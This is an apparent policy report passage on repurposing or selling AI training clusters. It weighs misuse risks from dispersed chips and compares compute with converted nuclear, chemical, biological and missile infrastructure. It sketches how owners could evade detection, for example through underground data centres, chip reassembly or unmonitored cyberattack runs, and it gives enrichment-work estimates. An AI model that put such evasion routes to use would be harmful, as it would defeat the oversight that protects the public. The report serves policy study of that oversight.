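Decentralised runs grew about eightfold in the roughly year and a half between the two models. Frontier runs have been growing fivefold a year, so the gap doesn't seem to have closed. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, though, and both projects had openly recruited contributors with data-centre GPUs. Ordinary devices are far less suitable. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on them would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and personal computers (cited in Astral Codex Ten).

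A training run the size of Covenant-72B's, at 0.1% of frontier scale, could reach Grok 4's level in about three years if Ho's best guess is right that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year. It could take longer if small runs benefit less from better methods. For now, scattered chips do not form a frontier cluster unless someone buys them and brings them back together.

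### What dispersal does to misuse

One argument for selling off a training fleet is that no buyer would then have enough chips for a frontier run. If an owner sold 220,000 H100-equivalents in lots of 1,000, each buyer would need almost two years to repeat GPT-4's training run and 46 years to repeat Grok 4's. A sale would also be harder to reverse than a lease. But the seller could use the proceeds to buy newer chips, which would undo the benefit.

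The opposite argument is that many unsupervised owners could adapt or run existing models. The same fleet, sold in lots of 16 chips, would go to 13,750 buyers. Each lot could hold a leading open-weight model in memory. At 1,000 tokens a second per chip, which may be optimistic for so large a model, each lot could produce 1.4 billion tokens a day, enough for about 14 attempts at a long cyberattack of the kind AISI tested. No provider would be able to notice the attack or close the account.

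Each argument is right about a different group of misusers. Dispersal makes it harder for a government or large company to train a new frontier model, as long as nobody reassembles the chips. A hostile government is the buyer most able to reassemble them, since it can pay high prices and use many intermediaries. Small groups gain some privacy from owning chips, but most can already rent what they need for fine-tuning without attracting attention. The added risk from small groups is therefore probably modest for each chip sold. It is probably greatest from well-funded criminals who want to run a large model for months without a provider watching.

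Registration would keep much of the benefit of dispersal, because a regulator could notice one buyer collecting many lots. It would do little to stop a registered owner from misusing 16 chips. A lease with good customer checks gives more control over that kind of misuse, but leaves a large cluster intact.

| Arrangement | Who can see the work | Who can stop it | US law in early December 2026 | Main remaining misuse risk |
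|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leased with customer checks | The provider sees the customer's identity and the size and probable type of large jobs | The provider or tenant | No general duty to check domestic customers; licences for large-scale access by restricted companies at overseas data centres | Small fine-tuning jobs, stolen accounts, and a return to large-scale training |
| Leased without checks | The provider has billing and traffic data but may not know who the user is | The provider, if it learns of a problem | The same, and missing customer information at an overseas data centre is a warning sign for suppliers | Large or small jobs for unknown subtenants |
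| Sold to a registered buyer | The buyer, and a regulator if it inspects | The buyer, or a regulator with legal powers | No general register; licences for some exports and changes of use abroad | Private use of existing models, and false or outdated registrations |
| Sold openly | Only the current holder | The holder, or the police if they find the chips | The same export rules, which are harder to enforce after repeated resale | Private use of existing models, smuggling, and reassembly into a large cluster |

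## What conversions of other dual-use infrastructure show

Governments have converted weapons material, weapons factories and missiles to civilian use for decades. Some of those conversions would be very hard to undo, while others lasted only a few years. Useful points of comparison with repurposed compute are what people changed physically, how long a reversal would take, who inspected the result and what knowledge remained.

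### Weapons uranium in power stations

In February 1993, Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and the United States agreed to buy the result as fuel for its power stations. According to *Looking Back*, by Pavlov and Rybachenkov, two former Russian officials, the 500 tonnes had become 15,200 tonnes of fuel by 2013, which generated about a tenth of US electricity.

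Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically need 4 to 5%, and weapons designers want about 90%. Russian plants turned the weapons uranium into a gas and mixed it with a much larger quantity of uranium gas containing 1.5% uranium-235.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) describes how American monitors tracked the uranium through the Russian plants. The weapon parts arrived in sealed containers that the monitors could not open, so they measured the gamma rays from the uranium inside. Workers cut the parts into shavings, burned them to make an oxide, and converted the oxide to gas. The monitors took more measurements along the way and put their own seals on the oxide canisters. From 1999, instruments also measured the mixing continuously. In return, Russian monitors had access to US plants.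 In *Update on HEU Downblending in Russia*, Thomas (2013) expected the checks in US plants to continue until the last of the fuel left, probably in 2015 or later.

Uranium suits this kind of inspection because mixing doesn't change the total amount. The weapons uranium contained roughly 450 tonnes of uranium-235, and the 14,700 tonnes of less enriched uranium contained about 220. The combined 670 tonnes or so made up 4.4% of the 15,200-tonne mixture, which is about right for reactor fuel. If the plants had held back a large amount of weapons uranium, the figures would not have matched.

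### Why dilution is easier to undo than it looks

The nuclear industry measures the effort of enrichment in separative work units. Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste, and the shares of uranium-235 in them are f, p and t. The work is

units = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

Making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium takes about 193 units of enrichment work if the waste still contains 0.3%. Reaching 4.5%, a typical level for reactor fuel, takes about 133 of those units, or 69%. The early stages take the most work because the plant has the most material to process. It starts with 218 kilograms of natural uranium but has only about 21 kilograms left to enrich after reaching 4.5%. A country with a stock of reactor fuel has therefore already done more than two thirds of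 the work of making weapons uranium.

American utilities could buy the diluted uranium instead of new enrichment. *Megatons to Megawatts program will conclude at the end of 2013* (2013), from the US government's energy statistics agency, the EIA, says this uranium met about a third of the need for enrichment services over the life of the programme.

By 2000 Russia was diluting 30 tonnes of weapons uranium into 900 tonnes of fuel each year. By the formula for enrichment work, recovering the weapons uranium from that fuel would take about 1.1 million units, compared with 5.8 million to make 30 tonnes of it from natural uranium. The Americans were paying for 5.5 million units in each year's fuel. Plants able to do that much work in a year could in principle have reversed a year of dilution in about ten weeks.

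NNSA, the US agency responsible for the monitoring, says that diluted uranium "can no longer be used for nuclear weapons". That is true unless someone enriches it again. The conversion lasted because the fuel left Russia and American reactors consumed it. Spent fuel contains some plutonium, but the fuel is highly radioactive, and extracting the plutonium takes a different kind of plant than enrichment does.

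The programme also left Russia with its weapon designs, its enrichment plants and, according to Western estimates cited by Pavlov and Rybachenkov, about 700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The plants produced the uranium enriched to 1.5% for the mixing, so the programme helped keep them in use.

Both countries had commercial reasons to continue, and the deal may have earned Russia as much as $17 billion. But commercial terms also nearly ended it. In 1996 Congress privatised the American buyer and restricted sales of part of the uranium, and the resulting payment dispute interrupted deliveries for more than six months. In 1999 some members of the Russian parliament wanted to withdraw because they thought the price was far too low and the country was giving up a strategic reserve. Rybachenkov argued against withdrawing at the hearing, so he is not a neutral witness, but the deal ran to its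 planned end.

### Enrichment plants and warning time

An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can make weapons uranium with the same centrifuges if the operator connects them in a different pattern or passes the uranium through them again. Because the plant keeps this capability, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it is not making weapons material and try to detect a change early enough for governments to respond.

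The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as the approximate amount needed for one bomb. Producing that much from fuel enriched to 4.5% takes about 1,700 units of separative work, which a large commercial plant with a capacity of 5.5 million units a year could do in under three hours. Reconnecting the centrifuges and getting them running properly would take much longer, so the warning time depends mainly on how long those preparations take and how soon inspectors notice them. Colossus 1 could similarly repeat GPT-4's training run in three days of computing but might need weeks of preparation first.

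Iran's underground plant at Fordow is a particularly close parallel to repurposed compute. Under a 2015 agreement with six other countries, Iran stopped enriching uranium there and agreed to turn the site into a research centre, partly for making isotopes used in medicine and industry. It removed more than half of the centrifuges but left about 1,000 installed. These changes, together with limits on Iran's other centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium, were meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

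The United States left the agreement in 2018. In November 2019 Iran announced that it would enrich uranium at Fordow again, and within days IAEA inspectors confirmed that it had started. By early 2023, after Iran had built up its stocks and installed better centrifuges, a senior US official estimated that it could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days.

The inspections at Fordow provided warning that Iran was ending the conversion, but they could not prevent it, because Iran still had the centrifuges and people who knew how to run them. The warning was useful only to the extent that other governments were willing to act on it.

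### The treaty standard for chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets a much stricter standard for conversion. It normally requires a country to destroy its chemical weapons plants. Article V, in the text that Lewik reproduces, lets a country ask to keep one for peaceful use only "in exceptional cases of compelling need". The member states then decide together whether to allow it.

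The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, publishes the detailed conditions in *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, part of the treaty's verification annex. The owner must destroy all specialised equipment and remove any building features that an ordinary chemical plant would not have. The converted plant may never handle chemicals on the treaty's two most restricted lists, which include nerve agents and many of the chemicals used to make them, and it needs special permission to produce anything else highly toxic.

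The country has to explain how its plan will prevent a "standby" capability to make chemical weapons. It must submit detailed plans at least 180 days before the work starts, and inspectors watch the work. For ten years after the conversion, they may enter at any time, see every area and piece of equipment, and take samples. The country reports on the plant every year. After ten years, the OPCW's executive council decides what further checks to make.

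Some countries wanted to use their old weapons plants temporarily to destroy chemical weapons. The treaty allowed this only if a converted plant would take at least as long to reactivate as one that was closed and under maintenance. The owner still had to destroy the plant within ten years of the treaty's entry into force.

Fourteen countries have declared a total of 97 chemical weapons plants. By August 2025, they had destroyed 74 and converted 23, according to UNIDIR (2026), the United Nations disarmament research institute. OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2019) reports the same totals for the end of 2018. NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, says that seven of the converted plants are still monitored.

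This record is good, but it covers only the plants that countries declare. In January 2016 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons that Syria had declared. A joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations later held the Syrian government responsible for a chemical attack in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. A rule on compute would have the same problem with undeclared data centres.

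### A civilian cover at Stepnogorsk

Biology is a harder case because civilian and military work can use nearly the same equipment. The Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then built a large secret programme under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) describes one of its main plants, at Stepnogorsk.

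Construction of the secret plant began in 1982 behind a civilian biotechnology plant called Progress, which supplied heat, electricity and some of the staff. The secret plant was meant to produce anthrax on a very large scale if a major war began. In peacetime most of its capacity stood idle, though its scientists developed weapons and also worked on vaccines, medicines and herbicides. By 1991 it had about 800 employees.

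In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military institute in Sverdlovsk and killed about 70 people, and the Soviet government had to cut back the work there. Between 1984 and 1987 it moved key specialists and equipment to Stepnogorsk. Scaling down one site did not end the programme, much as leasing out Colossus 1 did not end xAI's training.

In 1989 the Soviet authorities decided to convert some of Stepnogorsk's production lines to make insulin and other civilian products, and mothball the rest of the equipment. A mothballed line is the kind of standby capability that the chemical treaty forbids. The Soviet Union broke up before anyone carried out the plan.

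The end of Moscow's funding then changed the plant more than the plan might have. NTI's *Joint Stock Company Biomedpreparat Engineering Center* reports that many specialists left and that workers destroyed some of the military equipment. Kazakhstan turned the plant into a company making civilian products, but the company had difficulties, including high costs. The US Defense Department later dismantled the anthrax production plant. Kalmykov's *A Conversion Program Success Story* reports that some former staff moved to a new environmental testing laboratory with American help.

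Scientists keep their weapons expertise after a plant is dismantled. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), a report by the US Congress's auditors, cites an estimate that former Soviet institutes still had up to 5,000 senior biological weapons scientists who could pose a serious risk, and another 10,000 people with relevant skills. Officials at the six Russian institutes GAO visited said they had lost up to half their workforce, but that they had mostly let support staff go to keep senior scientists.

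The United States paid former Soviet biological weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would not sell their skills to countries such as Iran. Between 1994 and 1999 it allocated about $20 million to this work and funded more than 2,200 people. GAO thought the program had benefits, including American access to more than 30 of the roughly 50 nonmilitary institutes. But the money also risked keeping the old laboratories open and improving skills that the scientists could use for weapons. None of the project safeguards would stop them from later taking what they had learned to Russian military institutes, which remained closed to Americans.

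The biological treaty gave inspectors no right to check any of this, so each visit had to be negotiated. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* says that dismantling and security projects needed complex negotiations and different engineering solutions at each site. The size of the danger from departing scientists is also uncertain. Vogel's *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* says that researchers still have a poor understanding of how bioweapons knowledge spreads.

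### Missiles and mining chips

Russia converted some of its largest nuclear missiles into a space rocket called Dnepr, which it launched 22 times between 1999 and 2015. Satellites replaced the warheads, but most of the missile stayed the same, so Russia could presumably have turned it back into a weapon before launch. The START I arms treaty allowed such launches but still applied its rules to the missiles. Each launch made the conversion permanent by using up a missile, but serving customers does not use up a chip.

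Owners of graphics chips (GPUs) have already switched them from one use to another once, without any loss of capability. CoreWeave began in 2017 by using GPUs to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. It later rented out GPUs for other work, including AI, and had more than 250,000 of them by its 2025 share offering. In September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, and owners of mining GPUs around the world had to sell them or find other uses for them. The chips didn't need to be altered, and inspectors had no reason to track them.

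Most old mining machines had too little memory, and connections between chips that were much too slow, to train frontier models. CoreWeave bought most of its present fleet specifically for AI. Experience in running large numbers of GPUs probably carried over better than the early hardware did.

Bitcoin mining chips perform one particular calculation extremely fast and are useless for AI. Miners who moved into AI could reuse their buildings and power connections, but had to buy new chips or lease the space to someone who had them. This shows that a chip can be specialised enough to make training impossible. But Bitcoin chips can do almost nothing else either, whereas an inference-only AI chip would have to perform much of the same arithmetic that training uses.

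### Where compute fits

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Both are hard to make, and how much of either someone has limits what they can do with it. The paper compares the effect of compute on a model's capability with the effect of fissile material on a bomb's yield. It cites a correlation of more than 95% between training compute and scores on standard tests.

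That makes compute look like a better measure of danger than it did in the study by Mertens and colleagues, where it explained only about a third of the variation in scores. Correlations tend to be higher when the models vary widely in size, which may explain part of the difference. The lower figure is probably more relevant to a regulator comparing two models of similar size.

The uranium comparison works well for export controls, where the aim is to know who has the chips. It works less well for repurposing because a chip is a machine, more like the centrifuge that enriches uranium than the enriched uranium itself. Civilian work leaves either machine intact, so it can still make a dangerous product later.

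A trained model is a closer equivalent to enriched uranium. Making reactor fuel takes 69% of the separative work needed to make weapons-grade uranium, and training an open-weight model likewise takes most of the computation needed to produce a modified version. The later stages of training have usually added less than a tenth to the compute, so someone who modifies a finished model for misuse can skip a larger share of the effort than a country that starts from reactor fuel.

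The table compares the historical cases with two forms of repurposed compute. The times are rough, and for several cases nobody has published a good estimate.

| Case | Physical change | Time to reverse | Who inspected | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian weapons uranium | Dilution to about 4.4%, then use in US reactors | Perhaps ten weeks for a year's output with very large plants; no way back after use | US and Russian monitors | Weapon designs, enrichment plants and about 700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium |
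| Fordow enrichment plant | Removal of more than half the centrifuges | Days to resume enrichment | IAEA | About 1,000 centrifuges and their operators |
| Converted chemical plants | Destruction of specialised equipment | At least the time needed to replace that equipment | OPCW, for ten years or more | Ordinary chemical equipment and trained chemists |
| Stepnogorsk | Little at first, later dismantling | Unknown | No treaty inspectors; Americans by agreement | Scientists, many of whom left |
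| Dnepr missiles | A satellite in place of the warheads | Unknown before launch; no way back afterwards | START I partners, under the treaty's rules | Missile designs and engineers |
| Reassigned or leased cluster | None | Hours to weeks to restart, plus any notice period and the training itself | No regular inspectors | Chips, staff, software and model weights |
| Cluster without its long-distance interconnect | Removal of cables and switches | Probably weeks to months, depending on whether the owner kept the parts | No established system | Chips, staff, software and model weights |

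A reassigned cluster is most like an enrichment plant with a new production plan. Inspectors can check its current use, and governments may get some warning of a change. A leased cluster is similar, except that the owner and the tenant can each limit what the other does with it.

Neither would meet the chemical treaty's standard for conversion. The owner has destroyed nothing, and the whole fleet is a standby capability. A cluster serving customers would probably fail even the rule for temporary conversions. Its chips are running, its cooling works and its staff are on site, so it could return to training sooner than a cluster that was shut down and sealed.

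Removing the interconnect is closer to converting a chemical plant because it takes away equipment used mainly for large-scale training. To meet the treaty standard, the owner would have to destroy the parts rather than store them, and inspectors would need access for years afterwards. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) considers international limits of this kind on the size or networking of data centres.

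The rules for converting chemical weapons plants do not fit AI clusters well. They require the owner to destroy a plant's specialised equipment but allow ordinary equipment to stay. In an AI cluster, GPUs are the most important equipment for training, and the commercial service needs them too. The switches removed from a converted cluster are standard commercial products, so the owner could probably replace them more easily than equipment for handling nerve agents.

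Wasil and colleagues pair each way of detecting a violation with an example from another field and a way to evade it. For instance, the IAEA uses satellite images to check what countries say about their nuclear sites, but a country could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underground. They expected in 2024 that detecting forbidden training inside a known site would probably require chips that record their own activity. Newer methods that measure network traffic or power may reduce that need, but an AI inspector still has a harder job than an inspector checking uranium enrichment in a pipe.

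Hendrycks and colleagues note that chips, unlike uranium, are designed by people, who could build in features that report a chip's location or disable it in the wrong country. They also call for inspectors to verify the disposal of chips that owners declare broken or obsolete, as they do for chemical and nuclear materials. This would stop owners from removing chips from the register and secretly selling them.

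### Where the comparison breaks down

Some conversions of compute look more effective because AI chips become outdated within a few years, whereas uranium-235 remains usable for hundreds of millions. A ten-year inspection period, like the one for chemical plants, would outlast most of the chips. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a cluster that could do a frontier run today would have about 1/3,000 of the necessary compute after five years, even if every chip still worked. A temporary conversion may therefore be enough to keep an old cluster from ever training another frontier model.

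However, the compute needed for a given dangerous capability keeps falling, so AI inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold, while nuclear inspectors can use the same one for decades. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb fell threefold a year, the slowest of the rates in the earlier estimates, it would drop from 25 kilograms to less than one kilogram after three years. At tenfold a year, it would drop to 25 grams in the same period.

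A cluster can lose chips while the compute needed for a given capability also falls. Suppose 62% of Colossus 1's chips still work in five years and the compute needed to match GPT-4 falls threefold a year. The cluster could then train a model that capable in about half an hour, compared with three days now. Even if its owner considered it obsolete, a regulator worried about that level of capability would have more reason to watch it than before.

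Another difference is that model weights can be copied. Monitors could follow the uranium because each kilogram that went into the mixing had to come out again. A company can copy its weights in minutes and keep using the original, so monitors cannot rule out that a copy has left by checking what remains. In this respect weights are closer to the knowledge of the Stepnogorsk scientists, but they are easier to move. Someone with the weights needs only suitable chips to use them, while a scientist has to be willing to leave, can work in only one place at a time and may need years to train a successor.

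A company that repurposes its compute normally keeps its researchers too. Many specialists left Stepnogorsk because the money ran out, but a developer that serves more customers earns revenue it can use to pay its researchers. GAO worried that American grants would preserve skills the United States wanted to see decline. Commercial AI revenue could do the same on a much larger scale, though many of these researchers also build safeguards, and a regulator would not want them to leave.

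Perhaps the most important difference for misuse is what the customer receives. A household that uses electricity from diluted weapons uranium gets no nuclear capability from it, but a customer of an AI service can use the model directly, including abilities that may help him attack someone. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments that watch for dangerous AI projects to spare data centres that only serve consumers, which makes sense when the concern is a rival country's next model. They separately want AI companies to detect and block misuse by customers.

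Chlorine is a closer parallel to commercial AI than electricity is. Industry uses it in large quantities for ordinary purposes, and no country could reasonably destroy every plant that makes it. The OPCW's investigators in Syria had identified 18 likely or confirmed chemical attacks by late 2019, and 13 of them involved chlorine.
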